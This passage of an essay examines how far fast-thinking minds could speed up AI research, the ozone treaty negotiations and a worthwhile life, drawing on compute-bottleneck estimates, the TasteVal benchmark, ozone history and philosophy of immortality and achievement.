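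The claim about companies also depends on the industry, since extra designers would hardly have sped up Moderna's vaccine. In their conclusion, Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a thousand years of new science could arrive in one year, but they assume that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, imagines AI systems running millions of research projects in parallel and guesses that they would increase the world's research effort more than a hundredfold. It acknowledges in a footnote that the need for physical work could significantly limit the effect on growth, but suggests that AI might design robots to do that work. Robots would remove the wait for human workers, but projects would still have to wait for reactions to finish, crystals to grow and patients to respond to treatment.

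### When the experiment is a computation

AI research seems to avoid these problems, because its experiments also run on computers and don't require anything to grow or react. To test a new training method, a researcher uses it to train a model and measures how well the model performs. Faster chips would speed up the experiments, but they would also speed up the mind, so the wait would feel just as long to it.

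A training run also proceeds in rounds, called steps. In each step, the computer processes some text, measures the model's errors and adjusts the model slightly, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Developers can use more chips to process more text per step, but beyond a certain point this hardly reduces the number of steps needed. A month-long run lasts 83 subjective years for a kilo-em.

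Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is also scarce. A fast mind needs chips to think with, and its experiments need chips too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* asks how well more thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. If thought and compute matter equally at the start, a common version is:

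**research = (½ × thoughtʳ + ½ × computeʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above one, economists call the inputs substitutes, and below one, complements. Suppose a laboratory gets a thousand times more thought but no more compute:

| σ | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (either input can fully replace the other) | 500 times |
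| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 (the Cobb–Douglas formula) | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 (thought is useless without more compute) | None |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite thought could only double the rate of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should respond by using much more compute per researcher. The four companies did, which led to an estimate of 2.58.

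In the second model, Whitfill and Wu replaced total research compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more compute as the best AI systems grow. If compute gets ten times cheaper but each experiment needs a hundred times more of it, each experiment costs ten times as much. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that researchers can do nothing useful without more large experiments.

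The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. Whitfill and Wu consider whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, this acceleration is plausible. If σ is below one, compute eventually caps the research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that condition is fairly unlikely to hold.

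The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments, the main input in the second model, the same for every company and year.

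Later theoretical work has mostly left the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including human labour, data, and the compute needed to run the AI researchers.

Smaller experiments might also help. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large one. Human researchers already do this, so it would change Whitfill and Wu's conclusions only if fast minds learned to do it better than humans. A mind with subjective centuries to study old training runs might, but somebody would still have to train a large model to check its predictions.

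### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Better choices could also make scarce compute go further. *You can’t skip exploration* distinguishes between gathering more data, learning more from each observation, and choosing more informative experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two together in AI systems and human experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and compared them with the best human attempt on each. They recruited 24 experts for the human attempts, who could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. Each participant could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and could run only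 one experiment at a time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much between problems. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

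The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models seem to reach expert results much sooner without going much further beyond them.

Because each attempt runs one experiment at a time, the 2.3 refers to time saved on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run and a larger cluster are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. They think efficiency with parallel experiments is probably improving even faster, but they did not measure it.

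One of their tests comes close to measuring what a fast mind could gain by thinking while it waits. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to make numerical predictions of results, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, at 53% higher cost. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Longer thought may help, but in this test it did not come close to replacing the experiments.

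A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between identical runs made an average error below 0.21 impossible. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

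These predictions concerned small changes to familiar methods. A reviewing model sorted 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly invented component. The human experts had not invented one either. The AI systems were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

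The problems were also unusually convenient. Scoring one typically took less than ten minutes, and every participant knew exactly what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure how large the drop is.

TasteVal also supplied the problems, so it did not test whether a model could tell which ones were worth solving. *TastyBench* calls this ability strategic taste, and compares it to choosing which mountain to climb rather than how to climb it. AI systems look weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, and compared their choices with the judgements of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those judgements 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice and an estimated 77%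 for humans. A poor choice of project matters more as experiments get longer, because a fast mind might have to wait subjective centuries to find out that it chose badly.

### A faster researcher in a company that has not sped up

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small, tidy problems carries over to research at the largest AI companies.

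Google DeepMind's experience is a reason for caution. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

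Both findings can be true. Suppose choosing and running small experiments takes half the time needed to develop a new model, and the final training run, testing and managers' decisions take the rest. Making the experiments 2.3 times more efficient would then make the whole process only 1.4 times faster. Even a model a hundred times as efficient as the experts would not quite double the pace. The company would also have to let the AI choose the experiments, and the figure for code changes suggests people were still closely involved.

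In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more optimistic. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This could reflect a change since October. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it compares capability over time.

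## The ozone treaty: political action among slower people

The managers of an AI company can decide for themselves how much of their research to hand over to AI. But a fast mind that wanted an international treaty would need many governments to agree, and nobody could order them to hurry. The ozone treaty is a useful case because it worked, so its delays can't be explained by failure.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it, 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage this layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light frees their chlorine atoms,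 which destroy ozone in two steps:

**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

### Ninety-two years of waiting

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by the start of 1996, and developing countries by 2010. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

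| Period | Years | What people were mainly waiting for | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1974 – May 1985 | 10.9 | Measurements | 10,900 |
| May 1985 – September 1987 | 2.3 | Negotiation | 2,300 |
| September 1987 – January 1989 | 1.3 | Ratification | 1,300 |
| January 1989 – January 1996 | 7 | Substitutes and new equipment | 7,000 |
| January 1996 – about 2066 | 70 | The atmosphere | 70,000 |

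The 2066 date comes from the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full report. The next is due at the end of December 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, puts recovery later, in the 2070s. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen roughly a third of the way back to their level before the hole. At that pace, the other two thirds would take another fifty years, until about 2075.

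People took about 21 of the 92 years. If fast minds had cut those to nothing and the atmosphere had still needed 70 years, the whole project would have gone only 1.3 times faster. But every year of delay also put more CFCs into the air. Once emissions of a gas stop, the amount left decays exponentially, so:

**years to recover = average lifetime × ln(peak amount / 1980 amount)**

CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, lasts about 100 years on average. Its concentration was about 300 parts per trillion in 1980 and peaked at about 545 around 2003, so the formula gives a recovery time of 60 years, ending in 2063. In the late 1980s it was rising by about 18 parts per trillion a year. If the whole phase-out had happened five years earlier, the peak would have been about 455, around 1998, and recovery would have taken 42 years, until 2040.

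Acting five years sooner would therefore have cut another 18 years from the atmosphere's recovery. The model is crude, since it covers only one gas and leaves out leaks from old refrigerators and foam. But it shows that Amdahl's law can underestimate the value of speed when a problem grows while people wait.

### Where five years might have come from

For the first eleven years, scientists tried to find out how large the loss would be. Ozone varies so much with the seasons and the weather that they could hardly detect a change of one or two percent. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984. The estimates changed partly because laboratories kept remeasuring the reactions. A kilo-em with the same measurements would have reached similar answers. None of these estimates included the Antarctic ozone hole, which depends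 on reactions on cloud particles in extreme cold. A kilo-em might have thought of such reactions, but somebody would have had to test them in a laboratory.

A kilo-em could have gained more from data people had already collected. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey found that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the fall too, but a computer program flagged the lowest readings as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. A kilo-em that examined every reading as it arrived might have noticed the hole two or three years earlier. It would then have wanted to see the hole again, which would have meant waiting for the next southern spring, the only season when the hole opens.

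Governments could also have acted on less evidence. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans because of the theory and laboratory work, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

In March 1985, two months before the British paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but required no cuts. Talks on cuts began in December 1986 and took four sessions over nine months. In Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. They still didn't know for certain what caused the hole. On the day they signed, an American research aircraft over Antarctica collected some of the clearest evidence that chlorine was responsible. Its measurements showed much less ozone wherever there was more chlorine monoxide.

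A fast mind could have done very little to speed up ratification. The negotiators had set 1 January 1989 as the earliest date the treaty could take effect, and at least 11 members, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption, had to ratify it first. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988, but the European Community did not join until 16 December.

A stand-off between industry and governments delayed substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980 because customers wouldn't pay more for a safer chemical unless the law required it. Governments hesitated to ban CFCs before industry had a replacement. Chemists already knew about HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars, so a fast mind would not have needed to invent it. Companies still had to find a cheap way to make it, build factories,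 and expose rats to it for two years to check for long-term harm.

Earlier detection might have saved two or three years, and starting on substitutes earlier might have saved another two or three, so a total of five years seems possible. But most of that saving would have depended on governments and companies responding to an earlier warning.

After the phase-out, a fast mind could do little except watch and prepare. In 1991 Ralph Cicerone and colleagues calculated that releasing ethane or propane over Antarctica might bind the chlorine. Three years later they added one more reaction to their model and found that ethane could deepen the ozone hole.

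Even observing the ozone layer's recovery takes patience, because the weather affects the hole from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years and attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds. Better analysis can help separate the treaty's effect from the weather's. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) did this by looking for the pattern of change across months and altitudes that falling chlorine should cause.

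A fast mind could also look for gaps in the treaty. The negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because they thought that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven years. Someone studying the production figures could have warned of this sooner, but governments would still have to agree on new rules.

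### Boring hard boards

In "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture published in 1919, the sociologist Max Weber called politics "a strong and slow boring of hard boards". He thought it required both passion and a sense of proportion, and suited only people who could carry on after every disappointment. Weber meant politicians who lived at the same speed as their opponents. A kilo-em would have needed to persist for the 2,300 subjective years between the discovery of the ozone hole and the signing of the treaty in Montreal.

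A kilo-em speaking to humans in slow motion could hold about a thousand conversations at once, enough to lobby every member of the US Congress. But each member would still need time to listen, ask advisers, and find out what colleagues and voters thought.

Arguments alone did not persuade China and India, which joined the treaty only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that the fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. A fast mind could have proposed the fund earlier, but other people still had to agree to pay for it.

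Trust takes time because people judge one another partly by how they behave over the years. Suppose that half of all governments always keep a treaty and the rest always cheat, and that inspectors catch a cheat in half of all years. After n years without a violation:

**chance that a government is reliable = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)**

The chance of compliance is 67% after one clean year, 89% after three and 97% after five. A fast mind can do the calculation instantly, but can't get the fifth annual report before the fifth year. Better inspection would help much more than faster thinking. If inspectors caught a cheat in nine years out of ten, a single clean year would raise the chance of compliance to 91%.

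The ozone treaty has had this problem. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of another chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. More measuring stations might have exposed the cheating years earlier. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

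Other governments might also find a fast delegate hard to trust. A twelve-week break between sessions would last 230 subjective years for a kilo-em, and its colleagues could reasonably wonder whether it still held the views it had expressed at the previous session. It could reassure them by pausing during the break, but it would then lose the time to prepare.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limits. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. One of their examples is electricity, which did little for factories' productivity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

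The example is good evidence about human organisations but weaker evidence about organisations of fast minds, which could rearrange their work at their own speed, as a community of kilo-em mathematicians could run its own seminars. The argument applies most strongly when the slower people have a right to decide, as they did in Montreal. Amodei's "constraints from humans" include many of the same delays.

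Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's capabilities do. But they object to treating existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to ask whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster, and the same question applies to treaties.

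### What a fast delegate could do

The four sessions that produced the Montreal Protocol took about three weeks of the nine months. Delegates spent the rest consulting their governments, studying proposals and waiting for the next meeting. In a twelve-week break, a kilo-em could model the effects of every proposal, draft a treaty for each likely combination of objections, and prepare an answer to each reply in advance.

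How much time this saves depends on the number of parties. If two governments each take a week to answer the other, and one starts answering instantly, the talks go twice as fast. If 25 delegations prepare their answers at the same time, each round lasts until the slowest one finishes, so one fast delegate usually saves no time. To shorten the talks, that delegate would have to eliminate whole rounds, for example by finding a compromise in December that the others would have reached only in February.

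Calculation has sometimes changed minds in this way. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury describe a dispute over mining the deep seabed. India, representing developing countries, wanted companies to pay $60 million in advance for each site, and the United States wanted no advance payment. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the Indian proposal would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford a smaller fee. Both sides changed their positions. The model probably had more influence because it contradicted both of them. Delegates might be much more suspicious of a model from their fastest opponent.

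Many delays in treaty work look avoidable. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026 and argued into the early hours of Saturday before agreeing on $695 million for the fund. They failed to settle rules on data reporting and illegal trade, so they will continue that discussion next year, which is a thousand subjective years later for a kilo-em. They did agree to use software to translate documents and to try cutting a five-day meeting to four.

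The treaty had already removed a much larger delay by letting governments tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 governments used this rule to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding new chemicals still requires ratification. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and according to WMO, 164 of the nearly 200 parties had ratified that amendment by September 2025.

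It is harder to say how much of the scientific assessment is avoidable procedure. Under NOAA's published timetable for the 2026 edition, authors submitted rough drafts in April 2025, outside experts spent a month reviewing the next version that autumn, and a second outside review followed in April 2026. A kilo-em could have written the whole report in a day, but would then have waited more than 1,700 subjective years between the first drafts and the final deadline. But governments that distrust one another accept these reports partly because hundreds of scientists from many countries have written and checked them. A faster report from a single author might be just as accurate but persuade far fewer people.

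### Agreement without time to deliberate

If a kilo-em in 1985 had worked out which treaty governments would eventually accept, and had persuaded them to sign it the same afternoon, the ozone layer would have benefited just as much from the cuts, and sooner. Fewer people would have developed skin cancer, which is a strong reason to prefer the quick agreement.

The governments, however, could not have known whether they would have chosen this treaty after thinking about it. A mind that can get signatures in an afternoon could probably get them for a bad treaty too. Governments that hadn't yet argued with their own industries about the cost might have refused to ratify the treaty, or withdrawn from it later.

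Even if a fast mind could predict perfectly what people would consent to, it could use the prediction to choose which proposal to make, but it would still have to ask them. Similarly, a surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation after a long discussion, but most people think the surgeon should still have the discussion, because the decision belongs to the patient.

Deliberation may not need to take long, though. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other subjects with one another and with experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. This is a reason not to treat people's first opinions as final, but the change still took days, and the talks that led to Montreal took nine months.

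Most citizens never deliberated about CFCs. They relied on legislators and diplomats to do so, and few people think this makes the treaty invalid. If every delegate had a kilo-em copy, the copies could hold nine months of talks in less than seven hours, with as much argument as the humans would have had. Each copy would begin with its original's loyalties and opinions, so it might represent that person better than most diplomats represent their citizens.

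But the copies would have heard nine months of arguments that their originals had not, and might have changed their minds in ways the originals didn't understand. The human delegates would need to read the draft, question their copies and consult their governments before they could honestly agree to it. If this took a month, the treaty would be ready about eight months sooner, and the copies would wait 83 subjective years to learn whether the people they represented accepted it.

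## How much of a worthwhile life can proceed by thought alone

The delegates' copies could fill those 83 years with mathematics, chess and one another's company. Whether they would live well depends on how much of what people value is possible without the outside world, and on how long those activities stay worth doing.

### Jobs that people can do from home

Nobody has measured how much human activity is purely mental. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) has the closest estimate, which is that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than the rest and account for 46% of wages. The share of jobs that can be done from home is lower in most poorer countries.

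Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database that describes the work in about a thousand occupations. They classified an occupation as impossible to do at home if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day or operating vehicles was very important to the work. They then used official employment figures to add up the jobs in the remaining occupations. Their first version put the share of jobs that could be done at home at 34%, but somebody later pointed out a coding error in it.

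Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* gives 37% as an upper bound on how much work could be done from home, and says that only about 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. More recent surveys by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis suggest that Americans now spend roughly a quarter of their paid working days at home. That figure reflects what workers and employers choose, so it doesn't replace the estimate of what would be possible.

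We can't learn much about fast minds from either number. Dingel and Neiman count nearly all teaching jobs as possible from home, because a teacher can give lessons by video. But a 45-minute lesson would last a month for a kilo-em, and the children would still need years to learn to read. An architect working from home also has to wait for clients and builders. The estimate can also understate how much work is done by thought, since a physicist who has to visit a laboratory may spend most of the week thinking. Paid work takes up only about three and a half hours a day, averaged over all American adults and the whole week, and the figures leave out friendship, sport and raising children.

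A more useful division looks at how often an activity needs something from outside:

| Activity | Examples | What a kilo-em waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained thought | Proving theorems, composing music, playing chess with another kilo-em | Nothing outside its computer |
| Thought that needs occasional results | Designing drugs, engineering, politics | Each result, for subjective years or centuries |
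| Continuous bodily engagement | Full-size joinery, nursing, dancing with a human | Every movement |

Most human lives contain all three, but a fast mind could not keep the human proportions and stay fast. To dance with a human, an em has to slow down to human speed. If it does this for a share f of its subjective time and runs at k for the rest, then:

**subjective years per calendar year = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)**

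At k = 1,000, an em that spends a third of its life at human speed lives only three subjective years per calendar year. If it spends a hundredth, it lives 91. Even a thousandth, about nine hours in each subjective year, reduces the total from 1,000 years to 500. An em that lives close to a thousand years per calendar year must therefore spend almost all of them thinking, or using a virtual or miniature body.

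### Reasons to go on living

The philosopher Bernard Williams asked in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) whether anyone could enjoy a life without end. He called a desire categorical if it can settle whether to go on living, as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up can. Wanting lunch can't settle that question, because people want lunch only if they are going to be alive.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams added the idea of a ground project. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that this is a categorical desire so closely tied to a person's existence that it gives their life meaning and carries them into the future, and that it may conflict radically with morality. A ground project need not be selfish, since someone's could be to end a famine.

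Williams took the title of "The Makropulos Case" from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine is known by the initials EM (unrelated to Hanson's "em"). As Fischer (1994) retells the story in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, EM's father gave her an elixir that stopped her ageing when she was 42. She is now 342, bored and indifferent to everything, and she decides to stop taking the elixir and die. A kilo-em would live through her three extra centuries in less than four months.

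Williams thought EM's boredom was no accident. If her character stayed the same, everything that could happen to a woman of that character and make sense to her would eventually have happened. If it changed enough for her to enjoy new things, the earlier EM would have had little reason to look forward to the later one's life.

A slow world might keep a fast mind from running out of desires. An em that wants a disease cured can't exhaust that desire while the trial is still running, even if the trial lasts a thousand subjective years. But the desire only gives the em a reason to be alive when the result arrives, so it could pause until then. To have a reason to live through the wait, it needs desires for things it can do in the meantime, such as mathematics or spending time with an equally fast friend.

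John Martin Fischer, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, replied that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music and sex. Fischer distinguishes these from self-exhausting pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to overcome a fear of heights, which a person may never want to do again. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) emphasises Fischer's condition that people must space repeatable pleasures out, because anyone would tire of the same meal three times a day.

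A kilo-em could space out virtual meals as it liked, but live music by humans would be harder to enjoy. A weekly two-hour concert would come round every 19 subjective years and last 83 subjective days, and the em would hear a note that vibrates 440 times a second as one pulse about every two seconds. The em would do better to wait for the recording and play it back a thousand times faster, though it would miss the experience of attending live.

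Repeatable pleasures can make a long life pleasant, but it is less clear that they can give it direction. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin later distinguished self-focused desires, such as wanting a warm biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as wanting one's child to enjoy the biscuit. A fast mind can satisfy most self-focused desires at its own speed. But if its child is human, it has to wait while the child eats the biscuit.

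1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives another reply to Williams, that some categorical desires may be inexhaustible. Its main example is a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works. This example suits someone who lives forever at human speed, but not a fast mind, which would spend most of its life waiting for new observations. The article's other examples, friendship and self-improvement, suit a fast mind better.

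The same article considers whether people could recycle old desires by forgetting that they had satisfied them. A kilo-em might forget without trying, and after a few subjective centuries it could reread a favourite novel with no idea how it ended. Forgetting on that scale would make an old pleasure new again, but the em would also lose much of what it had learned, and Williams might have asked whether it was still the same person.

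### Whether an em is already in the experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with something deeper than a world other people made up.

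An em that lives in a virtual house can really prove a theorem or befriend another em there, so its life is not the same as being plugged into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick objected that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. That objection applies to an em that falsely believes it is curing cancer, but not to one that knows it is playing chess.

The complaint about man-made worlds is harder to answer, because a virtual forest contains only what follows from its program. Mathematics may be an exception, since no programmer decided how the prime numbers are distributed. In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick described the contact people want as exploring reality and responding to it, altering it, and creating new things. A fast mind can explore through mathematics and create by writing novels, but it has to wait when it wants to alter the physical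 world.

Nozick relied on what readers imagined they would choose, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose that they had been in Nozick's machine all along and could now leave. About half preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to give up a familiar life. An em that had spent centuries among virtual forests might be just as reluctant to leave them, but it might still be missing something.

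### Achievement without apparatus

Many philosophers think achievement makes a life better in itself. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of the product, such as a cure for cancer or a work of art, does not fully explain this. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Bradford describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. Difficult work exercises the will, which Bradford counts among the characteristic human capacities that are good to exercise for their own sake.

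A proof is a product, so by this standard a life of pure thought could contain great achievements. Speed would not diminish them, because a theorem that takes a year of struggle still takes a kilo-em a subjective year of struggle, although only nine hours pass on the calendar. Waiting contributes little unless being patient takes effort. An unfinished experiment has no product yet, so an em that loses interest in ninety of its hundred projects has done a lot of difficult work for only ten achievements.

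Sukaina Hirji objects in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) that this theory focuses too narrowly on the will. Hirji holds that an achievement fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. A gifted em's solution to a deep problem would then count as an achievement even if it took little effort, because the em would have used its reason to the full.

Games are the clearest case of difficulty that people choose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there. Suits imagined a Utopia where people could have anything they needed without effort, and argued that they would spend their time playing games. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes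 more skill.

Erspamer and Ridge found a contradiction in Suits's account of Utopia. Suits thought that games needed inefficient methods, but he defined inefficiency so that nothing in Utopia could be inefficient. By his own definition, its people could not play games at all. The problem does not arise for a kilo-em in a world like ours, because computer time still costs money.

In the first half of *Games and the Good*, written with Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka uses Suits's definition of games to explain why skill at them is worth having. He argues that good games are difficult, that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that it is also good to love something for the feature that makes it good. None of this requires a body, and Hurka counts chess as a purely cerebral game.

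Hurka also offers a rough way to compare achievements. Each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. If four of the seven are means to two larger goals, two for each, and those two are means to the last, the total is 17. If the seven form a chain, each a means to the next, the total is 28.

This creates a difficulty for fast minds that Hurka had no reason to consider. If each goal needs a week-long experiment, the arrangements with the most value also take longest:

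| Seven goals | Value | Calendar weeks | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Four serving two serving one | 17 | 3 | 57 |
| In a chain | 28 | 7 | 134 |

A fast mind can avoid waiting by running many separate projects, but by this measure it then loses much of what makes a project worth having. Hurka calls the model artificial, and would probably give less credit to a chain of goals of the same type, so the exact figures don't matter. But the conflict seems real, because people admire an achievement partly for how each stage built on the one before, and stages that depend on each other can't all be done at once.

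Purely mental work largely avoids this conflict, since a kilo-em can complete a chain of seven theorems in an afternoon. Some work on old data avoids it too. Hurka applies the same arithmetic to knowledge, so a principle gains a unit for every fact it explains. A fast mind that found the principles behind seven known facts would therefore know something more valuable without making any new observations.

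Aristotle would have seen even less reason to worry. As Hurka explains, Aristotle distinguished activities that aim at something beyond themselves, such as driving to Toronto, from activities that are complete at every moment, such as contemplation. The drive ends on arrival, but contemplation can continue indefinitely, and Aristotle thought it was the better of the two. A mind that shared this view would not need a goal beyond contemplation and could be content however fast it thought.

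Hurka disagrees with Aristotle but ranks games below equally difficult work that does some good. He argues that we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, because Mandela's efforts also freed people. If he is right, a kilo-em could spend its waits playing excellent chess, but the chess would be worth less than an equally hard struggle that cured a disease or ended an injustice, and most such struggles need physical feedback.

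### What *Deep Utopia* adds

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people can turn to hobbies and self-improvement. In deep redundancy, even those lose their point, because tiny robots can exercise a sleeping body and AI can write a new skill directly into the brain.

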